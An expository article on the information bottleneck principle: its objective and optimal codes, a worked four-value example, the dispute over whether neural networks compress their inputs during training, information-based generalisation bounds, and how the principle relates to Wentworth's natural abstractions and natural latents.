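# The information bottleneck principle and what it says about learned abstractions

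## The principle: compress the input, keep what predicts the target

The information bottleneck principle is a rule for deciding which details of an input to keep when the goal is to predict a separate target from it. By this rule, a good representation of the input is as short as possible while preserving as much as possible of what the input reveals about the target. The principle belongs to information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) named the principle and formulated it mathematically. Researchers have since used it to argue that neural networks learn by this kind of compression, and that different minds compressing the same world arrive at the same abstractions.

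### What counts as relevant

Shannon (1948) deliberately left meaning out of information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he called it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer designing a telephone line has to know how many different messages it might carry, but not what they are about. Ignoring meaning doesn't work for writing a summary, because the writer has to leave things out and some matter more than others.

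Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, solves part of the problem. The engineer first picks a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to represent an input value x by a codeword t. The theory then gives the smallest number of bits per input that keeps the average distortion under a chosen limit. But the distortion function determines which features of the input matter, and the theory doesn't specify how to choose that function.

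Tishby and colleagues use speech as their example. A transcript's entropy is orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave's, so speech can be compressed a great deal without losing a word. But nobody can write down the correct distortion function for sound, because it would depend on the listener's auditory system and even on the sounds the listener heard in early life. Tishby and colleagues instead choose a second variable, the target, and let it define what is relevant. Compression can discard the voice if the target is the transcript, but if the target is the speaker's identity, it must keep the voice and can discard most of the words from the same recording.

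With the information bottleneck, someone still has to make a choice, but of a target rather than a distortion function. This is usually easier because data often come with a target, such as the three-dimensional structure of a protein sequence or the stimulus that triggered a nerve signal.

### The objective

Call the input X, the target Y and the representation T. The mathematics needs three quantities:

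- **Entropy**, H(A), is the uncertainty about A: roughly, the average number of bits it takes to specify A's value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely values have 2.
- **Mutual information**, I(A;B), is the average number of bits that knowing A removes from one's uncertainty about B. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, KL[p || q], is the average extra penalty for predicting with the probabilities q when the true probabilities are p. It is zero only when the two match.

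The principle then says to choose the code, meaning the probabilities p(t|x) of assigning each input value x to each codeword t, so as to

minimise I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The first term is the complexity of the representation, and the second is its relevant information. The trade-off parameter β sets how much added complexity is acceptable for each extra bit of relevant information. The assignment of inputs to codewords may be random. In such a "soft" code, the same x can go to different codewords at different times.

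T must depend on Y only through X, so the encoder cannot use Y directly. T therefore cannot carry more information about Y than X does, and I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T).

At β = 0 only complexity counts, and the best code maps every input to a single codeword. This code stays optimal for β up to 1. As Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026) explain in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, relevant information never exceeds complexity, so in this range the objective cannot fall below zero, and the single codeword scores zero. As β grows without limit, the best code becomes arbitrarily detailed.

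Equivalently, we can set a limit on complexity and keep as much relevant information as that limit allows. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace an earlier, slightly different form of the problem to Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it in 1975 to simplify a proof about the information that two variables have in common.

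All of this assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. In practice people estimate it from samples, and for years they had no guarantee about the error. *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck* later gave finite-sample bounds on that error.

### Four values and three codes

Suppose X has four equally likely values, for which Y is 1 with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Y is then 1 half the time overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Three natural codes are one that keeps all four values separate, one that merges the first two into one symbol and the last two into another, and one that maps all four to a single symbol.

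| Code | Complexity (bits) | Relevant information (bits) | Objective at β = 3 | Objective at β = 10 | Objective at β = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.278 | 0.17 | −1.78 | −7.34 |
| All four values | 2 | 0.325 | 1.03 | −1.25 | −7.75 |

Lower values are better. The first bit of complexity adds 0.278 bits of information about Y, and the second adds only 0.047 more. Among these three codes, the single point is best when β is below about 3.6 (1/0.278), the full code is best above about 21.4 (1/0.047 before rounding), and the two groups are best in between. Soft codes may do better than all three, and at β = 3 one does, as the next two parts show.

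### The optimal code

Tishby and colleagues prove that any optimal code must satisfy

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β · KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β),

where Z(x,β) just makes the probabilities add up to 1 (and the divergence is in natural-logarithm units). In words, an input value goes mostly to those codewords whose forecast for Y resembles its own. Codewords already in frequent use get a head start, and a larger β makes the sorting sharper.

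The solution in rate-distortion theory has the same form, but its exponent contains a distortion function that the engineer chooses. Here the divergence follows from the objective. Since T depends on Y only through X, the relevant information that a code loses, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), equals the average of KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)]. The data fix I(X;Y), so raising I(T;Y) is the same as lowering the average divergence. The bottleneck objective is therefore a rate-distortion objective with the divergence as its distortion.

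The example confirms this. Merging the first two values gives them a shared forecast of 0.8. The divergence is 0.053 bits from 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.041 bits from 0.7 to 0.8. The average, 0.047 bits, equals the gap between the full code and the two groups.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy interpret the same fact through a forecasting task. A forecaster sees only T, states probabilities for Y, and receives a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Solving the bottleneck problem gives the fewest bits per input that keep this penalty below a set level. This ties the objective to a task someone could actually face, whereas the 1999 definition only subtracted one mutual information from another.

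### Computing it

The equation above is not yet a recipe, because the forecasts p(y|t) on its right-hand side depend on the code that it is supposed to determine. Tishby and colleagues therefore solve it by going round in a loop. Starting from some initial code and a chosen number of codewords, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Recompute the code p(t|x) from the equation, using the current p(t) and p(y|t).
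2. Recompute how often each codeword occurs: p(t) = Σₓ p(x)·p(t|x).
3. Recompute each codeword's forecast, p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x)·p(x|t), which averages the forecasts of the inputs that the codeword stands for.

Each step minimises the same quantity, complexity plus β times the average divergence, while holding the other two distributions fixed. That quantity can never go below zero, so the process must converge. However, the quantity is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) only in each of the three distributions separately, not in all three together, so different starting points can lead to different codes, some of which are not the best available. This has not changed since 1999. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) extends the objective to other measures of information and also proves that the value never rises from one step to the next, but it still does not guarantee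 that the algorithm finds the global optimum.

The four-value example shows how the loop can get stuck. If two codewords are assigned by coin flip, whatever the input, both predict 0.5. Each input's divergence is then the same for both codewords, so step 1 returns the coin flip, and the loop stays there at any β. If instead β = 3 and the first two inputs start out slightly more likely to get the first codeword, the loop settles on a soft code that sends the four inputs to the first codeword with probabilities of about 0.89, 0.74, 0.26 and 0.11. This code has a complexity of 0.33 bits and retains 0.12 bits about Y, for an objective of about −0.03. That is better than the single point's zero, while the other two hard codes are both worse than zero at this β.

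### The information plane

The information plane is a graph with complexity on the horizontal axis and relevant information on the vertical axis. Every possible code is a point on it. The bottleneck bound is the curve of maximum relevant information attainable at each level of complexity, so no code can lie above it.

The slope of the bound at the point that a given β selects is 1/β, wherever the bound is smooth. A small β picks out a steep stretch near the origin, where bits are still cheap in terms of what they buy, and a large β picks out a flat stretch further along. The bound is concave, so returns diminish. (The 1999 paper has the curves leave the origin with infinite slope. That cannot be right, since relevant information never exceeds complexity and the slope is therefore at most 1.)

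When the bound is concave with a finite slope at the origin, nothing is worth encoding until β passes a threshold. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) derive a formula for a value of β above which some non-trivial code must beat the single point. For the four-value example, the formula gives 2.5, well below the 3.6 at which the two-group code starts to win. They also trained networks on an approximation of the objective, using images of handwritten zeros and ones with a fifth of the labels flipped. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and just above it accuracy rose sharply.

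Further thresholds follow as β increases. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, define them as the values of β at which the current best code changes from a minimum to a saddle point, so that some small change to the code lowers the objective. They show that at each threshold, T begins to capture the strongest correlation between X and Y that it had missed. In image classification, each threshold corresponded to the network starting to distinguish a new class. For the four values, their condition puts the next split, where the code begins to separate 0.9 from 0.7, near β = 16. The comparison of hard codes put it at 21.4, so soft codes again make the distinction at a lower β.

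The simplest case is when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning bell-curve variables with a linear relation. The best T is then a linear projection of X plus noise. For two single variables with correlation ρ, information about X is worth keeping only when β is above a threshold of 1/ρ², which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5. When X has many dimensions, directions are added to T one at a time as β rises, starting with the one most strongly correlated with Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a case with four directions whose thresholds are about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. As β passes each threshold, the number of dimensions in T jumps, but complexity and relevant information change smoothly.

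Park and colleagues count only two cases with exact solutions of this sort: discrete variables and jointly Gaussian variables. They also prove that for a family of heavy-tailed variables closely related to the Gaussian, the analogous linear code is strictly worse than the best one.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

The minimal sufficient statistic, an older concept from statistics, compresses X without losing anything relevant to Y. A summary of X is sufficient for Y if, given the summary, the rest of X doesn't help predict Y. It is minimal if every other sufficient summary determines it. When X has finitely many values, the minimal sufficient statistic groups together the values that give the same probability distribution over Y.

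In the four-value example all the forecasts differ, so merging any values loses information about the target, and the minimal sufficient statistic is X itself, at 2 bits. If the forecasts were 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be the two-group code, at 1 bit. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement that merging lose no information. It allows merging values whose forecasts are merely close, and β sets how heavily the lost information counts against the compression gained. It also allows random assignment, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note can make the objective strictly lower than any deterministic code can.

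The usual reason for relaxing the standard is that exact minimal sufficient statistics are rare. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), which Tishby co-authored, says that they exist only for very special distributions, the exponential families. This is too strong, since the four-value example has one. Under the usual conditions, only those families have a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the sample grows. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) points out that when X is continuous, the equivalence between solving the bottleneck problem and finding a minimal sufficient statistic holds in only one direction, so minimising the objective is not formally guaranteed to find one.

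If Y is fully determined by X, the minimal sufficient statistic is just a copy of Y. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the bound then rises with slope 1 until complexity equals H(Y), and is flat after that. Every finite β above 1 selects the corner point, where the code is a copy of Y, so varying β no longer traces out the trade-off. (They attach β to the complexity term instead, so their values are the reciprocals of these.) At β = 1, all points on the sloped section are equally good. A code that reports Y with some fixed probability and otherwise outputs zero can reach any of them, depending on the probability. Such a code is optimal under the principle, though few people would call it an abstraction. Kolchinsky and colleagues believe that most real classification problems are deterministic or nearly so, since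 each input usually has one correct label.

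## Do neural networks learn by compressing their inputs?

A neural network labels an image by passing it through a series of layers, each a set of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed curve, its activation function. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels the training examples correctly. It is harder to explain why the network also labels new images correctly, or generalises, when it often has enough weights to memorise every training example. One proposed explanation is that training makes the layers discard whatever in the input doesn't bear on the label, as they should under the bottleneck principle.

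### Layers as successive codes

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer's output as a representation T of the input X. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so no later layer can recover what an earlier one has lost about the label Y. Complexity and relevant information therefore cannot increase with depth. The layers form a path on the information plane, and one can ask how far each lies below the bottleneck bound. Deeper layers should correspond to smaller values of β.

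Tishby and Zaslavsky also gave a reason why compression should help with new data. A representation can appear more informative about Y on the n training examples than it really is. The finite-sample bounds from *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck* limit this overestimate to the order of K·|Y|/√n, where K is the number of codewords and |Y| the number of labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), as the effective number of codewords. Reducing I(X;T) by one bit then halves the limit, as would using four times as many examples. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation. The bound doesn't establish this, because the error can be small even when its upper limit is large, so a network that never compresses could still generalise.

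### The 2017 experiment

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then measured what happens during training, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their input X was a pattern of 12 bits, representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label Y was a yes-or-no property that stays the same when the sphere rotates, with a little noise added, so X carries about 0.99 bits of information about Y.

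The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve with outputs between −1 and 1, except in the final layer, which used a similar curve with outputs between 0 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies from different random starting weights by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, recorded the bin of every neuron's output for each of the 4,096 patterns, and computed I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the counts.

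Relevant information rose in every layer for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Complexity then fell slowly for most of the remaining epochs, out of about 10,000. The layers ended up very close to the bottleneck bound. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made three claims that later work has argued over:

1. Training has a fitting phase and then a longer compression phase.
2. Compression is largely responsible for the network's ability to generalise.
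3. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that complexity, I(X;T), falls because of randomness in training. Once the error is small, the average adjustment to the weights becomes small compared with the variation from batch to batch. In their networks this happened at around 350 epochs, just when complexity began to fall. In their account, the weights then move almost at random and drift towards the most disordered distribution that keeps the error low. They argued that this also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, complexity falls.

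The same mechanism would explain why depth helps. The time random wandering takes grows exponentially with each further bit of compression, so splitting the compression among several layers is quicker. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) still captured the relevant information poorly after 10,000 epochs, while one with six captured all of it at the output within 400.

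One of their own results fits poorly with the second claim. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase reduced the information about the label, and they blamed the overfitting largely on compression. They also wrote that the two phases needed to be tested on larger problems. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they had confirmed the change in the weight adjustments but had not measured information.

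### The reply to each claim

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) and again in an updated version (2019). They ran the original code and got the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Complexity rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, and with two other methods of estimating information.

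A single neuron is enough to show how measured complexity depends on the size of the weights. The neuron multiplies a bell-curve input with standard deviation 1 by a weight w and applies tanh, and the result is sorted into 30 bins. The measured complexity can be at most 4.9 bits, and it comes close to that when w is about 0.9, because the outputs then spread almost evenly over the range. As w grows, more inputs land on the flat ends of the tanh curve. At w = 10, about 87% of them fall in the two outermost bins, and the measured complexity is down to about 2 bits. For very large weights it approaches 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow in training, so the measured complexity of a tanh network rises and then falls. ReLU is flat on only one side, and its measured complexity keeps growing with the weight.

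For the link to generalisation, Saxe and colleagues found networks of all four kinds:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity fell | tanh network, original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Complexity did not fall | ReLU network; linear network | linear network in a setting prone to overfitting |

A linear network has no activation curve, so its information is easy to calculate exactly once one assumes a fixed amount of noise. These cases are small and can't rule out that compression helps on average, but they show that a network can generalise without compressing its inputs and can still overfit when it does compress them.

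They tested the role of randomness by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples for every update and so removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained this way compressed just as strongly. The change in the weight updates also appeared in networks that did not compress. They also objected that the disorder in the theoretical argument is disorder across many training runs, which gives no general reason why the weights from one run should leave the input as uncertain as possible.

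Saxe and colleagues did find a different kind of compression. They trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were only noise. Information about the 70 rose at first and then fell, while total complexity showed no compression phase. The network discarded irrelevant information while fitting the relevant part, rather than in a separate phase. This is arguably closer to the principle than the 2017 result was, but a plot of total complexity doesn't show it.

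The original authors responded during peer review with a public post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (ICLR is a machine-learning conference). Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) quote its central charge in *Information Bottleneck*: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The post included a ReLU network that showed two phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the two other estimators and again saw no compression with ReLU. Noshad and other researchers later applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU case and saw compression.

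By 2021, six studies had observed a compression phase, six had not and nine had reported mixed results, according to Lorenzen and colleagues, who drew on a review by Bernhard Geiger. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the six negative studies with Alex Alemi. It examined infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which the information is feasible to compute. The study forms part of his dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

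### What the measured fall consists of

In an ordinary network, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer does not fall during training, so a better estimator could not have settled the dispute.

1. A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. Knowing X therefore leaves no uncertainty about T, and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of T.
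2. If the inputs and activations vary continuously, T can take infinitely many values, and I(X;T) is generally infinite.
3. If the inputs are a finite data set instead, an invertible activation function such as tanh almost certainly gives each input its own pattern of activations. I(X;T) is then the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 4,096 patterns that is 12 bits, before, during and after training.
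4. Binning gives a lower number by treating nearby activations as equal. The result can't exceed the number of neurons times the logarithm of the number of bins, and it changes when the bins do.

Later layers of the network receive the exact activations, not the binned ones. Saxe and colleagues compare binning to adding noise after the fact, and point out that networks computing the same function can then differ in complexity. For example, multiplying one linear layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but noise of a fixed size then hides less of the input.

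Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and others (2019) studied networks that actually add noise to their activations while they run, which makes I(X;T) finite and able to change. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, this work showed that compression in such networks comes from clustering. As training draws inputs of the same class closer together, the noise blurs them into one another and T no longer identifies the exact input. If all 4,096 patterns ended up in two equal clusters, each much tighter than the noise, complexity would drop from 12 bits to 1. Binned estimates also fall, since points that move close together tend to share a bin. The 2017 plots may therefore have reflected a real change in the layout of the activations, though not a loss of information. Lorenzen and colleagues caution that noisy networks differ in kind from the deterministic ones people normally use.

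Their own solution was to remove the approximation. They trained networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, so that T was discrete in the running network and they could calculate I(X;T) exactly. On the 2017 task, repeated 50 times for each activation function, the output layer compressed in both cases. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. So binning alone did not produce the original finding, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it doesn't hold for every network. (Binning did cause trouble elsewhere. With 30 bins, relevant information in the ReLU network appeared to increase from one layer to a later one, which is impossible.)

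The MNIST results are more damaging to the theory. Small compression phases appeared only in a ReLU network whose design forced them by passing everything through a layer of two neurons, and that network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks got above 95%, and they lost so little information that complexity stayed at its maximum.

Researchers have since found compression in larger networks. Wickstrøm and others (2023) used a kernel-based estimator and reported both phases in VGG16, an image network. Some research has moved to quantities that are easier to measure. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well a simple decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image networks. In seven of them, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the recoverable share of the variance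 fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. But untrained layers with random weights also lose detail, and training increased the loss in some designs and reduced it in others. The best predictor of the loss was how tightly the layer's size squeezed its input. Trained networks therefore discard detail in this practical sense, but much of the loss comes from their architecture.

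### When the input determines the label

Even with perfect measurement, the theory has a problem with ordinary classification, where each image has one correct label. As the previous section explained, Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that every finite β above 1 then selects the same code, a copy of the label. They confirmed this with networks trained on MNIST to optimise the bottleneck objective. Whatever trade-off they set, they obtained only three results near the bound: no compression, a copy of the label, or a code that carries no information. Squaring the complexity term recovers the whole curve.

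The codes along that curve turned out to be poor abstractions because they grouped classes without regard to similarity. One of the MNIST solutions had three clusters: the digit 1, the digit 7, and the other eight digits together. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. Because the digits are about equally common, any split into groups of eight, one and one scores about the same. The objective measures information about the label but does not take into account which labels resemble each other, so tighter compression won't necessarily merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots.

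Finally, they question Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's description of early layers as giving up compression for prediction and late layers as doing the reverse. If a network labels every training example correctly, its last layer must contain all the information about those labels. Earlier layers can't contain less of this information than later ones, so every layer must contain all of it. The layers can then differ in complexity but not in how much information they have about the labels. Noisy labels leave some room for a trade-off, but not much if the noise is slight.

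Kolchinsky and colleagues also provide one of the cleaner tests of whether ordinary training compresses, because their network adds noise to the layer they measured, which makes I(X;T) finite. With no penalty on complexity, that layer kept about 11.5 bits of information on the image, although 3.3 bits are enough to identify the digit. Even a small penalty reduced this to the minimum. Networks can learn compressed codes, but this one did so only when the training objective penalized complexity.

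### Does compression explain generalisation?

Low complexity on the training data is not enough for generalisation. An encoder could memorise the label of every training example and output only that label. T would then be as short as possible and perfectly informative on those examples, but the encoder would be useless on new ones. Hafez-Kolahi and other researchers constructed an encoder of this sort. The older bounds don't account for this problem because they apply only when the encoder is fixed before the data is seen, whereas a network learns its encoder from the data.

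Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) repaired the argument by adding a second term, the information that the learned encoder contains about its training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the result the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the information bottleneck. It supports the claim that networks generalise if their representations are compressed and their encoders also depend little on the particular training examples, which is weaker than the 2015 claim. It does not show that ordinary training produces such networks, or that other networks must fail to generalise. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, likewise derives error bounds in which information lost in irreversible steps is one of three factors.

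Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, chose to redefine complexity instead. Their theory rests on synergy, the information that features give about a target only in combination. They measure it as

Syn = I(X;Y) − the average over features i of [I(X without i; Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)].

Suppose Y is 1 exactly when two random bits differ. Neither bit alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If Y copies the first bit, the synergy is 0. Westphal and colleagues used a complexity term based on synergy and found compression phases for five activation functions, including ReLU. The standard measure showed a compression phase only for tanh. In image networks of 20 to 110 layers, a related measure of synergy correlated with a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = −0.79).

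This does not support the 2017 claim, because the quantity that falls is no longer I(X;T). The measurements still use binning, which the paper defends as good enough for following trends. Its argument that synergy helps networks generalise assumes that a low I(X;T) helps them generalise, which is the point in dispute.

Yang and colleagues move compression from the representations to the weights. They start from an inequality for m training inputs Xᵐ, their representations Tᵐ and the learned encoder φ:

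I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ).

The first term on the right is the classical complexity with the encoder held fixed. The second measures how much the encoder depends on the data, and is provably at most the expected number of bits needed to write down the network's weights. The extra term in Kawaguchi's bound is also at most this number, so a network whose weights have a short description has a small correction term.

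Nobody knows the shortest description of a large network's weights, so Yang and colleagues bound its length with a quantity they can measure. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs and the same untrained network. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier blocks. The "prequential regret" is the number of bits this takes minus the number the finished network would need for the same labels. Yang and colleagues prove that when the finished network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the regret is, on average, at least the description length of the weights, and they derive a generalisation bound from this. On the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlations between regret and generalisation error were above 0.9.

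That is a much closer fit than anyone has shown for I(X;T), but the regret has an advantage because it is computed by scoring each intermediate network on labels that the network has not yet trained on, which is already a test of generalisation.

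## Does compression lead different minds to the same abstractions?

A mind is far smaller than the world it models, so it has to leave out most of the detail, whether or not its training reduces I(X;T). The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds will largely leave out the same detail. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the hypothesis into two claims, that parts of the world can be described by small high-level summaries and that many different minds learn to use the same ones.

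### What still matters far away

Wentworth's argument is mostly about the world. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he treated a mind's internal organisation as a separate matter, which may or may not come to reflect the abstractions found in the world.

Most details of a system matter only to what is close by. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has effects, but noise swamps them before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The cat's position and direction have longer-lasting effects, so the mouse has reason to track both, as does almost anything else that deals with the cat from a distance.

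Wentworth's "telephone theorem", for which Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof, makes part of this precise. When a message passes along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before, later links can lose information about the first but never regain it, as with the layers of a network. The amount of information therefore levels off, and in the limit only what the links pass on exactly survives. For example, if each link miscopies a bit 1% of the time, 0.92 bits of information about the original remain after one step and 0.013 after a hundred.

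The theorem covers only the infinite limit, while most useful abstractions apply at intermediate distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. Chan and colleagues agree that our universe has small summaries, but they think the evidence for this comes mostly from intuition and examples rather than from the theorems.

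Wentworth's later account, which doesn't need a chain, describes abstractions as functions of redundant information, meaning information that one could recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can work out a gear's rotation speed from the motion of any small patch of it, given the patch's distance from the axis, but one can't work out the velocity of a single atom from anything far away. One definition uses resampling, which means repeatedly picking a variable, erasing it, and drawing a new value for it based on all the others. Any information about the system's original state that survives many rounds must have been stored in more than one place.

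### The deterministic bottleneck

Chan and colleagues call this account and the information bottleneck "especially related". They single out a variant from Strouse and Schwab's *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck* (2016) as "quite similar in motivation", but do not offer a theorem that links this account to the information bottleneck.

Strouse and Schwab replace the complexity term with the entropy of the representation, so that the objective becomes

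minimise H(T) − β·I(T;Y).

Strouse and Schwab argue that I(X;T) measures how much information is needed to communicate X through T, while someone who has to store T usually cares about the size of T itself, H(T). The two quantities differ by H(T|X), the randomness in the code. If a code assigns every input to one of eight codewords at random with equal probability, I(X;T) is zero because T reveals nothing about X, yet storing T takes 3 bits. When Strouse and Schwab ran the original algorithm on synthetic data, it consistently found codes of this kind when β was small.

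Charging for H(T) removes any reason to randomise. The new objective is concave in the code's probabilities, so some code without randomness always attains the minimum. Each input x then goes to the single codeword t with the highest value of

log p(t) − β·KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)].

The original solution weighs the same two terms, but it can spread an input across several codewords. In the four-value example at β = 3, the soft code beat the single point under the original objective. It now scores 0.63, which is worse than the single point's zero, because its two equally common codewords take a full bit to store.

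The information bottleneck resembles Wentworth's account of redundant information. In both, the aim is a small summary that can be computed from the input and is informative about something else. With the bottleneck, someone has to specify what that something else is, whereas in Wentworth's account it is the other parts of the system. This comparison goes further than the one Chan and colleagues draw, and natural latents make it exact.

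### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent as a variable Λ that satisfies two conditions for the parts X₁, X₂, … of a system:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines Λ.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, divided into well-separated chunks. The temperature can be determined from any one chunk, and once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides no further information about the state of another.

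Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models of the same observations may contain different internal variables. It assumes that they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the observations into those two parts, and that each agent's variable satisfies mediation. Bob's variable is then guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

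To prove this, suppose Alice's variable is natural, so it can be read off from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, always with the same answer. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two readings can always agree only if just one value is possible. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his internal variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, or he could use X₂. If every variable Bob could use determines Alice's, then Alice's must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

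If both variables are natural, each determines the other, but if only Alice's is, Bob may know a great deal that she doesn't, such as the position of every molecule. The theorem does not imply that either of them will learn a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell state these results without using the bottleneck, but their definitions lead directly to it if we take X₁ as the input, X₂ as the target, and an exact natural latent Λ as the representation T.

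1. X₁ determines Λ, so I(X₁;Λ) = H(Λ). X₂ determines Λ too, so I(Λ;X₂) = H(Λ).
2. Because Λ adds nothing to X₁, the chain rule for information gives I(X₁;X₂) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
3. Mediation makes the last term zero.

Therefore I(X₁;Λ) = I(Λ;X₂) = I(X₁;X₂). Λ keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the target, and nothing else about the input. It lies at the same corner of the information plane as the copied label in Kolchinsky and colleagues' deterministic case, and it is optimal for every finite β above 1. (A label that the input fully determines is a natural latent of the input and the label.) The original objective also allows Λ with irrelevant noise added, but the deterministic version does not. The same results hold if the input and the target are swapped.

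Often no exact natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some quantity that accounts for all of the dependence between them. The four-value example fails this test because every value of X leaves both values of Y possible. A little noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ each hold a copy of one random bit, and the copies differ 10% of the time, then X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the copy in X₁. If they differ 0.1% of the time, the uncertainty is about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate like this, and they prove a version of the theorem in which small errors in the conditions lead to a small error in the translation.

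### A target from physics

In physics, the renormalization group is a set of techniques for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. In this framework, a quantity is relevant if its influence grows with the scale. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved that this notion of relevance agrees with the information bottleneck's for a broad class of physical systems.

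Physicists compressed one region of a system on the surface of a long cylinder while preserving information about its "environment", meaning everything beyond a buffer zone around the region. Correlations too short to cross the buffer don't count, because the buffer is part of neither the region nor the environment. When the buffer is wide, the best code depends on the region only through the quantity that the renormalization group ranks as most relevant. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down, that quantity is the magnetisation. Numerical solutions of the bottleneck equations for this model closely matched the prediction.

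As in the Gaussian case, nothing is worth encoding until β passes a threshold. Here the threshold is approximately

β = exp(4πΔ·L_B/L),

where L_B is the width of the buffer, L is the cylinder's circumference, and Δ is the quantity's scaling dimension, a number that is lower for more relevant quantities. A wider buffer leaves less to predict, so the threshold rises exponentially with its width.

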